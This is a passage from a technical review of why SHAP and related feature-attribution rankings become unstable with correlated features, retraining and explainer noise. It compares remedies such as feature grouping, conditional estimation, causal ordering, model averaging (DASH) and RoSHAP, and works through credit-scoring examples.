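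If SHAP values for a linear regression agree less with the weights, the cause could be inaccurate coefficients, unequal feature spreads, sampling noise or a switch to conditional SHAP values. Correlation can't make exact marginal SHAP misrepresent the fitted coefficients.

With 50,000 rows, the coefficients are probably accurate. Suppose the features have variance 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and two features' weights differ by 0.1. By the variance formula from the discussion of retraining, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 0.007 when the features' correlation is 0.2 and 0.02 when it is 0.9, so the two features would almost never swap ranks. Frequent swaps would require much noisier data, much closer weights, or features that can be predicted almost exactly from other features.

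Unequal spreads are another possible cause. If one feature has a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a weight of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 2, SHAP correctly ranks the second higher. The near-perfect agreement on independent data suggests spreads were not a problem there, but a procedure that creates correlations can also change the features' variances. Cickovic and Serafino don't report the weights, the noise level or the variances, so readers can't tell which of these causes applies.

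The other three models can differ from the true formula in more ways. If the features had equal spreads, exact marginal SHAP values of the true formula would rank them in the order of their weights. Any remaining disagreement for a forest or neural network must then come from differences between the fitted model and the formula, including on combinations of features that never occur.

Hooker and Mentch found that such differences can be large. They simulated 2,000 rows with ten features, of which only the first two were correlated, at 0.9. Those two and three others each had a weight of 1, and the ninth feature had a weight of 1.2. Linear regression ranked the features in the right order. Permutation importance for the forests and neural networks ranked the two correlated features above the three with the same weight, and often above the ninth as well.

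They attribute the error to extrapolation. Shuffling one of two correlated features creates rows far from any training data, where a forest has to rely on distant examples. In a smaller test, the outcome depended only on $x_1$, but the forest's predictions also varied with $x_2$ outside the region that contained data. The forest therefore did depend on $x_2$, but only for unrealistic rows. Flexible models ranked independent features correctly, and linear models ranked even correlated features correctly, so the error required both a flexible model and correlated features. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, argue that SHAP is exposed to the same problem because it splices values from different rows.

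The Bank Underground results still matter in practice, because an analyst who uses attributions to find out what drives defaults, rather than what drives a model of defaults, can be wrong even if the explanation of the model is exact. Cickovic and Serafino would also need to apply the attribution methods to the true formula to find out how much the methods themselves contribute.

### Other attribution methods on boosted models

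If SHAP caused most of the instability, other methods should be more stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* tested this on the Wisconsin breast cancer data with 50 boosted models. A pair of features counted as unstable if its flip rate exceeded 10 percent:

| Method | Unstable pairs out of 435 |
|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | 180 (41%) |
| Permutation importance | 396 (91%) |
| SAGE (approximate) | 401 (92%) |
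| Boruta-like method | 411 (94%) |

SAGE uses Shapley values to divide a model's accuracy, rather than a single prediction, among the features. Boruta compares each feature's importance with that of shuffled copies of the features. All three alternatives were much less stable than TreeSHAP, so SHAP is not unusually unstable on these data.

The paper concludes that collinearity drives the instability, not the attribution algorithm. It points out that 175 of the 180 pairs unstable under TreeSHAP were also unstable under permutation importance. But permutation importance was unstable for 91 percent of all pairs, so about 164 of the 180 would overlap by chance. The correlation of 0.46 between the two methods' flip rates is better evidence of a common cause, but it leaves most of the variation in those rates unexplained.

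The 435 pairs include weakly correlated ones, and a method can be unstable for reasons other than collinearity. When several features carry the same information, shuffling one of them may hardly reduce accuracy. Many features then have a permutation importance near zero, and small random differences determine their order. The results therefore suggest that the data contribute to the instability, but the gap between 41 and 91 percent shows that the choice of method matters too.

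Another experiment in the paper separated the explainer's noise from the effect of training. When KernelSHAP was run 20 times on one fixed neural network, each time with a different set of 50 background rows, 11 percent of pairs were unstable. With 200 background rows, the share was 4 percent. Across 20 networks trained from different random starting points, 87 percent of pairs were unstable. The perimeter and area of the largest nuclei never switched order when only the background rows changed, but had a flip rate of 40 percent across the networks.

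In the breast cancer experiment, training mattered far more than the explainer, whereas Hwang and colleagues found the reverse on their two large datasets. The difference may be partly due to the data and partly to the kind of ranking. The breast cancer experiment ranked features globally by mean absolute value. If a feature's background average rises slightly, its positive attributions shrink and its negative ones grow in size, so the mean absolute value changes little. Hwang and colleagues ranked the features separately for each person, so these changes could not cancel out.

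The paper's main measurements for XGBoost mixed several sources of instability because each of the 50 models had its own train-test split. In those measurements, 37 percent of pairs were unstable. When all models shared one split and only the seed changed, the share fell to 23 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to the test rows, but the training rows had also stopped varying, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

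### Stability as a property of a model and a method together

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that it makes no sense to call a model's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. They compare this to statistical significance, which depends on the test. They want studies that make general claims about stability to use at least two methods with different mathematical foundations.

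Their evidence comes from chest X-rays. They trained three image networks to recognize five conditions, first with most of each network frozen and then with more layers free to change. For 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, they measured how much the highlighted regions at the two stages overlapped. A value of 1 means identical regions. They did this with two methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, which use a network's gradients in different ways to highlight parts of an image:

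| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 appears most stable with one method and DenseNet201 with the other, which Elangovan and Ting describe as a complete reversal. However, ResNet50V2 comes last with both, so the choice of network makes some difference with either method. The networks changed between the two stages, and a faithful explanation should change if a network starts to use different parts of the image, so a low overlap does not necessarily mean that the explanation is faulty.

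The study did not test SHAP or tabular data, but the breast cancer results give the position some support there, since the share of unstable pairs depended on both the method and the type of model. Even so, a property of the pair can originate in the data. With exact copies, only the marginal ranking can reverse, but there is a choice between the copies only because the data contain both.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found a case where the method and the input image mattered much more than what the model had learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A watermark appeared mostly on dogs in the first version, equally often on both animals in the second, and not at all in the third. The networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images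 where it no longer indicated a dog.

The explanations barely reflected this difference. Five attribution methods, including a gradient-based version of SHAP, highlighted the watermark in all three groups, even for networks trained on images without one. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained at least 45 percent of the variation in the importance of that area, while its role in training explained at most 3 percent. These methods work on pixels and gradients, so the result may not carry over to SHAP for tabular data. But it shows that models that work differently can get similar explanations.

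### What each comparison isolates

The table lists what each experiment changed and which source of instability its result can therefore point to. Percentages of pairs are for global rankings on the breast cancer data.

| Comparison | What changed | What stayed fixed | Source it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear risk score | Background population | Model and applicant | The population used for comparison |
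| *VARSHAP*, true formulas | Outcome formula in a distant group | Explained point | SHAP's dependence on distant data, without training |
| *The Attribution Impossibility*, new seeds | Training seed | Training rows, test rows and method | Training (23% of pairs unstable) |
| *The Attribution Impossibility*, new samples | Training rows | Training seed and method | The data sample, through the model (10%) |
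| *The Attribution Impossibility*, one network | Background rows | Model | Explainer noise (11% with 50 rows, 4% with 200) |
| *The Attribution Impossibility*, four methods | Attribution method | Dataset and type of model | The method (41% to 94%) |
| Hwang and colleagues, explainer seeds | Background rows, sometimes also feature sets | Model and person | Explainer noise in individual rankings |
| Patel, frozen forest | Age bins | Model parameters | Changed inputs and background |
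| Hooker and Mentch | Type of model | Data and method | The fitted model, including its extrapolation |
| Elangovan and Ting | Attribution method | Networks and images | The method's effect on measured stability |
| Cickovic and Serafino | Correlations, and with them the fitted models | Types of model and methods | No single source |

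## Ways to make attributions more stable and what each one costs

Each remedy for unstable attributions addresses one source of instability and may not affect the others. For example, using more background rows reduces the explainer's sampling noise, but retraining the model can still change how credit is divided among features. Several remedies also change what the attributions measure.

### Giving credit to groups of features

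Grouping addresses the arbitrary division of credit among correlated features. Instead of separate numbers for salary and bonus, the analyst reports one number for income. The simplest way to get it is to add up the members' attributions, but the analyst can also treat the whole group as one player. The Owen value still gives each feature its own number, but it averages the feature's contribution only over orders in which the members of a group are added directly after one another.

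The earlier loan applicant, whose dataset lists her debt in two currencies, shows the difference. In the conditional game, the three methods give:

| Method | Each debt column | Debt in total | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate players, summed | 9.2 | 18.3 | 11.7 |
| Debt as one player | – | 20 | 10 |
| Owen value | 10 | 20 | 10 |

As with one-hot columns, summing the attributions does not undo the effect of the extra column, because history can still come between the two debt columns in an ordering. The Owen value excludes those orderings, so history gets the same 10 points as with a single debt column. The Owen values of a group always add up to what the group would receive as one player. Ranking the individual columns would still give a three-way tie here, so the ranking has to compare groups.

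Grouping also reduces computation. According to Miroshnikov and colleagues, the work grows with $2^g$ when $g$ groups are treated as players, and with $2^{g+s}$ for the Owen value within a group of $s$ features. With 20 features in five groups of four, that means 32 sets for the groups or 512 for the Owen value within a group, instead of about a million.

The gain in stability can be large. In the earlier example of two nearly identical features, a small change to the model moved their marginal attributions by about 10 each, in opposite directions. If the two features form one group, the changes cancel and the group's attribution moves by only about 0.14. *The Attribution Impossibility* adds a reason why the parts of a group are less steady than the whole. If a group's total is fixed, whatever one feature gains the others lose. For $m$ features whose attributions each have variance $\sigma^2$,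 the difference between two of them then has variance

$$2\sigma^2\,\frac{m}{m-1}.$$

For a pair, this is twice the variance that two unrelated attributions would have.

If the groups are independent and each is treated as one player, marginal and conditional values are equal, because SHAP fills in whole groups at a time and combining two rows breaks no correlations. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove this equality and conclude that marginal group values become as stable as conditional ones. Summing the individual feature values within each group gives equal marginal and conditional totals if the model also has no interactions between groups. With the Owen value, the group totals are equal but the division within a group may differ. For example, with only one group, the Owen value is the ordinary Shapley value, so the marginal and conditional values of two identical features still differ.

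Real groups usually remain somewhat dependent. Suppose two groups each amount to a single Gaussian score, the scores have a correlation of 0.3, and the model uses only the first. If both scores equal 2, the marginal values are 2 and 0, while the conditional values are 1.7 and 0.3. Some disagreement remains, though much less than at a correlation of 0.9.

Miroshnikov and colleagues group features by clustering them with the maximal information coefficient, which measures both linear and nonlinear dependence. Merging more features can make the groups more independent, but it also makes the explanation vaguer. "Income" may be a good enough reason to give a rejected applicant, but an auditor can't tell from it whether the model uses bonuses.

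### Estimating conditional values

Conditional SHAP values remove disagreement between models that comes from inputs that never occur, but they require a second model to estimate the dependence between features.

The Gaussian method assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Given the known features $x_S$, the unknown ones are then also normal, with mean

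$$\mu_{\text{rest}} + \Sigma_{\text{rest},S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S).$$

The algorithm draws values from this distribution, runs the model on them and averages the outputs. The copula method first uses each feature's ranks to convert it to a normal scale, draws values on that scale, and converts them back. It can therefore handle skewed features, though it still assumes Gaussian dependence between them.

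Regression methods avoid sampling by training a second model to predict the original model's outputs on the training rows from the features in $S$ alone. A regression that minimizes squared error estimates the conditional mean, which is $v(S)$. The drawback is that fitting a separate regression for each set requires 254 models for eight features and 16,382 for 14. A surrogate regression handles all sets with one model, whose inputs also indicate which features are missing.

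Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, compared these approaches in simulations with eight Gaussian features and 1,000 training rows. Assuming independence was enough when the features were uncorrelated, but was often the worst choice when correlation was high. With correlated features, the Gaussian and copula methods were usually the most accurate. Separate regressions improved relative to the other methods as correlation rose. The Gaussian method had an advantage because it assumes Gaussian features, and it did worse when the researchers switched to skewed, heavy-tailed ones.

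On real data the true conditional values are unknown, so they measured the mean squared difference between the full prediction and the estimated $v(S)$. Lower is better, but even a perfect estimate would not score zero. The table also gives the processor time:

| Dataset (features) | Independence | Gaussian | Copula | Best separate regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (7) | 8.67 (4 min) | 1.35 (4 min) | 1.22 (15 min) | 1.17 (2 min) |
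| Diabetes (10) | 0.203 (52 s) | 0.127 (3 min) | 0.127 (11 min) | 0.126 (2 s) |
| Red wine (11) | 0.145 (3.9 h) | 0.118 (4.1 h) | 0.107 (4.9 h) | 0.071 (9.4 h) |
| Adult census (14) | 0.041 (1.2 h) | – | – | 0.026 (35 days) |

On the abalone data, where features have an average correlation of 0.89, any method that models the dependence does far better than ignoring it. The best choice of regression depends on the model being explained. A linear regression sufficed for the diabetes model, while random forests did best on the wine model, itself a random forest. On the census data, the best method needed 35 days of processor time, although a simpler regression with smooth curves scored 0.033 in under three hours. As in the simulations by Aas and colleagues, methods are judged here against conditional values, so the results aren't evidence against marginal ones.

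With a small number of features, conditional sampling can be about as fast as marginal sampling. In one simulation, 250 explanations took 37 minutes with the Gaussian method and 36 with independence, because both spent nearly all of the time on about 16 million calls to a slow model. A separate regression took 100 seconds in total, of which only half a second came after training.

Newer models may reduce the training time. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. It takes the training rows as part of its input and predicts without further training, so nobody has to fit a new model for each feature set. TabPFN was the most accurate method in most of their comparisons. In the others, it was only slightly worse than the best method and ran in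 a fraction of the time. However, methods that assumed the right distribution did better in the hardest Gaussian simulation. Olsen and Christensen also only tested datasets small enough to go through every feature set.

Error in the estimated values is separate from their stability. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* obtains confidence intervals for global importance by cross-fitting, which evaluates the auxiliary models on data that were not used to fit them.

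### Corr-SHAP

*Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) combines the Gaussian approach with a new way of sampling feature sets. It shrinks noisy correlations towards zero when estimating the covariance, and replaces unknown features with their conditional means. It samples sets of highly correlated features less often because it treats them as redundant, then reweights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

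The reweighting cannot correct the error that comes from using conditional means. Suppose two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and a model outputs 1 if $x_2$ is above 2 and 0 otherwise. If $x_1$ is 2, the conditional mean of $x_2$ is 1.8, so Corr-SHAP's default sets the output to 0. But $x_2$ exceeds 2 in 32 percent of such cases, so the conditional expectation of the output is 0.32. Tree-based models, including the XGBoost models in the paper's experiments, change their output only at thresholds like this one.

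El Hamdi and colleagues conclude that their method has lower variance than KernelSHAP and about the same running time, but give no figures for either. They report the median ratio of the two methods' attributions, which is 1.00 on all four datasets. This ratio compares the typical size of the attributions but does not measure how much they vary between runs.

One test of Corr-SHAP uses four almost identical features, of which only $x_1$ determines the outcome. Corr-SHAP spreads the credit over all four, while Leverage SHAP, a more efficient variant of KernelSHAP, gives nearly all of it to $x_1$. The researchers count Leverage SHAP's result as a failure, but it could equally be a correct account of a model that relies on $x_1$, so the test doesn't settle the dispute over value functions.

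### Using a causal order

Asymmetric Shapley values average only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. The analyst has to know which features come before others in the causal order, but not how strong the effects are. Causal Shapley values require a diagram that shows both this order and where a correlation comes from a common cause.

When the causal order is known, the division of credit between correlated features is no longer arbitrary. For the model $f = x_1$, with a correlation of 0.9 and a row in which both features equal 2, the ordinary conditional values are 1.1 for $x_1$ and 0.9 for $x_2$. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the asymmetric values are 2 and 0. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, they are 0.2 and 1.8, because $x_2$ now comes first.

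Asymmetric values can keep a ranking stable when ordinary conditional values do not. The conditional ranking reversed between the two retrained models, $1.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ and $0.9x_1 + 1.1x_2$, at a correlation of 0.99. If $x_1$ is placed first in the causal order, it receives about 3.98 of the 4 points in both models. The impossibility theorem does not apply, because neither model gives $x_2$ the larger value. But this stability comes from the assumed order, so the ranking will be equally stable if the analyst has the order backwards, even though it will be wrong.

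The attributions still depend on the correlations in the data. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) derives symmetric and asymmetric Shapley values for a linear model with three related variables. The slope between a variable's attribution and its own value differed clearly between the two methods. Stronger correlation also made the attributions scatter slightly more around those slopes, because each attribution also depends on the other variables.

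### Averaging over many models

Averaging attributions over independently trained models reduces the variation that comes from training, since chance choices between correlated features tend to cancel. The simplest version, seed averaging, trains the same kind of model with many random seeds. Caraker and colleagues propose a more elaborate one called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which has five stages:

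1. Train 200 XGBoost models with random settings. Each tree may use only 10 to 50 percent of the features, so different models rely on different members of a correlated group.
2. Keep the models whose validation score is close to the best one. On real data, this meant within 5 percent.
3. Start from the best model and repeatedly add the one that uses the features most differently from those already chosen, up to 30 models.
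4. Compute marginal SHAP values for each chosen model and average them.
5. Measure how much the models disagree about each feature.

The table shows the stability of both methods and of the usual single best model, again measured by the average Spearman correlation between repetitions. Seed averaging used 30 models.

| Data | Single best model | Seed averaging | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, linear, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
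| Synthetic, nonlinear, correlation 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California housing | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

On the breast cancer data, seed averaging alone achieves most of the improvement. The selection in stage 3 seems to add little. Models picked at random from DASH's filtered pool reached 0.919 on the breast cancer data, and taking the most accurate models gave 0.976 on the superconductor data, better than DASH. Where DASH beats seed averaging, it is more likely because its models have different settings. DASH is also not better on every measure. In the linear simulation, the top five features overlapped between repetitions by 92 percent with seed averaging and 86 percent with DASH, though this difference was not statistically significant.

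The figures for real data don't include the effect of new training samples, because the data stayed fixed. In a separate simulation, Caraker and colleagues crossed seven datasets with seven model seeds. Compared with the single best model, DASH cut variation due to model selection by 86 percent but variation due to the data by only 31 percent, because averaging can't correct for a training sample that happens to favour one feature.

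DASH took 140 seconds per repetition, compared with 44 for the single best model and 234 for seed averaging. The comparison with seed averaging is doubtful. Another procedure in the same table took 249 seconds to train 200 models and explain only one of them. Something other than the number of models and explanations must therefore have affected the times.

A more serious drawback is that the averaged attributions may not describe the deployed model. SHAP values are linear in the model, so with shared background data the averaged attributions are exactly those of a model that averages the chosen models' outputs. Suppose a lender deploys $f = x_1$, the averaged models are half $f$ and half $g = x_2$, and both features have mean 0 in the background data. For an applicant with both features equal to 2, the average gives each feature 1, although the deployed model ignores $x_2$. If the average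 model predicts a different risk from the deployed one, the attributions also don't add up to the right total for the deployed model. Caraker and colleagues accept this and recommend DASH as an audit of the deployed model's ranking, not as a replacement for it. A lender could also deploy the whole ensemble, which would make the explanation exact but require running every model for each prediction.

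Averaging can also give credit to a feature that has no effect. In a simulation where two features had a correlation of 0.9 and only one affected the outcome, the other received 8.9 percent of the credit under DASH and 6.8 percent in the single best model. At a correlation of 0.95, its share under DASH rose to 17.3 percent.

Averaging SHAP attributions over retrained models ranks two features reliably only if their average attributions differ. Suppose the gap between two features averages 0.1 over retrained models, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single model reverses their order 37 percent of the time, while an average of 30 models reverses it only 3 percent of the time. If the average gap is zero, either order is equally likely, however many models the analyst trains.

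DASH's diagnostic for such cases, the Feature Stability Index, divides the standard deviation of a feature's attributions across models by the feature's importance. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a way to find correlated features without computing correlations. In their simulations it rose with correlation, but its rank correlation with true importance was about −0.99, so a high value mostly indicates that a feature is unimportant. The accompanying plot splits the features at the median, so about half always count as unstable.

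### Repeated estimates and RoSHAP

Another approach is to report the variation, or to build it into the ranking. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, refit the model on many bootstrap samples, which are random draws of rows with replacement, and compute SHAP values for the rows left out of each sample. For each feature they add up the absolute values and calculate

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j},$$

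where $P_{0j}$ is the share of refits in which the feature gets no credit at all, $m_j$ is its median importance in the other refits, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation over all of them. A feature with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 scores 20, while one with 8 and 2 scores 32 and ranks higher. The score rewards consistency, but it no longer shows how far a feature moves predictions.

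Their simulation had 600 rows and 1,000 features, 10 of which carried a signal. With 1,000 refits, eight of those ten ranked in the top 12 and the lowest ranked 85th. With ten refits, eight still ranked in the top 12, but the lowest fell to 317th. With a single SHAP run, five ranked in the top 12 according to the results table (four according to the text), and the strongest signal received no credit. Repetition clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show whether the formula also helped, because it leaves out the plain average of SHAP values over the same refits.

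The formula may also penalize correlated features. Suppose two features are identical and each refit uses only one of them, so that each gets an importance of 10 in half of the refits and 0 in the rest. Each then has $P_0 = 0.5$, $m = 10$ and $s = 5$, and scores 10. A less important feature that has no copy, with a median of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, scores 36. The simulation did not test this, because it drew the features independently within each class.

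Xiang and colleagues used RoSHAP to select features from real datasets, then retrained models on those features. The retrained models were accurate on a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements. Three splits of that dataset had earlier produced perfect classifiers with different top genes. On a dataset of 166 molecular features, RoSHAP performed about as well as the other selection methods.

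For a single prediction, Hwang and colleagues recommend treating one SHAP run as a draw from a distribution. A lender could report that debt ranked first in 14 of 20 runs and income in the other six, which is more informative than the ranking from any one run. However, one set of explanations for 9,000 borrowers took the researchers about 24 hours on a graphics processor, and five runs took five times as long. If the noise comes only from the background rows, averaging five runs with 100 rows each gives the same result as one run with all 500. An analyst who only wants a more stable attribution can therefore do one run with the larger background, but separate runs also show how much the attribution varies.

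### Removing correlated features

If a model is trained without one of two correlated features, attribution can no longer shift between them. In a linear model with coefficients of 1 for two features with variance 1 and correlation $r$, dropping the second feature and refitting raises the first one's coefficient to $1 + r$. The smaller model loses 5 percent of the variance of the original predictions when $r$ is 0.9 and 25 percent when $r$ is 0.5.

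*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes a cautious way to remove correlated features. The researchers started with the 25 features with the highest SHAP importance and removed the lower-ranked member of each highly correlated pair until 20 remained. They never removed a top-ten feature, because doing so often reduced the model's performance. As a result, correlated pairs can remain at the top of the list, where an unstable ranking matters most.

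The procedure is partly circular because it uses the SHAP ranking to decide which feature to keep, and that ranking is unreliable for correlated pairs. With a retrained model, the researchers might have kept the other feature. It is better to choose on other grounds, such as which feature is easier to measure or to explain to an applicant. Even then, the remaining feature gets credit for information it shares with the dropped one, so a high attribution for salary may partly reflect bonuses.

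### What to record

None of these remedies makes the choices behind an explanation unnecessary, so a reader needs to know what they were. A record for a credit model might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Value function | Marginal, from interventional TreeSHAP, in log-odds |
| Background data | 1,000 random rows from all applicants in 2025 |
| Encoding | Age in years; occupation as one target-encoded column |
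| Seeds | 20 retrained models, each on a new sample of rows; 10 background draws for the deployed model |
| Ties | Salary and bonus changed places in 9 of 20 models; reported together as income |

The background entry should also mention any summarization, such as K-means, because summarizing changes the population used for comparison. Training seeds and explainer seeds should be counted separately. Caraker and colleagues suggest recording the deployed model's ranking next to the average over many models and listing unstable correlated features as a group instead of ranking them individually.

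The same researchers propose deciding what counts as a tie by testing whether the average gap between two features differs from zero across retrained models. With enough models, this test will detect almost any gap. In the example with an average gap of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, 100 models give a test statistic of 3.3, which is highly significant, yet 37 percent of individual models reverse the order. Since a lender normally deploys one model, the record should include that percentage as well as the test result.
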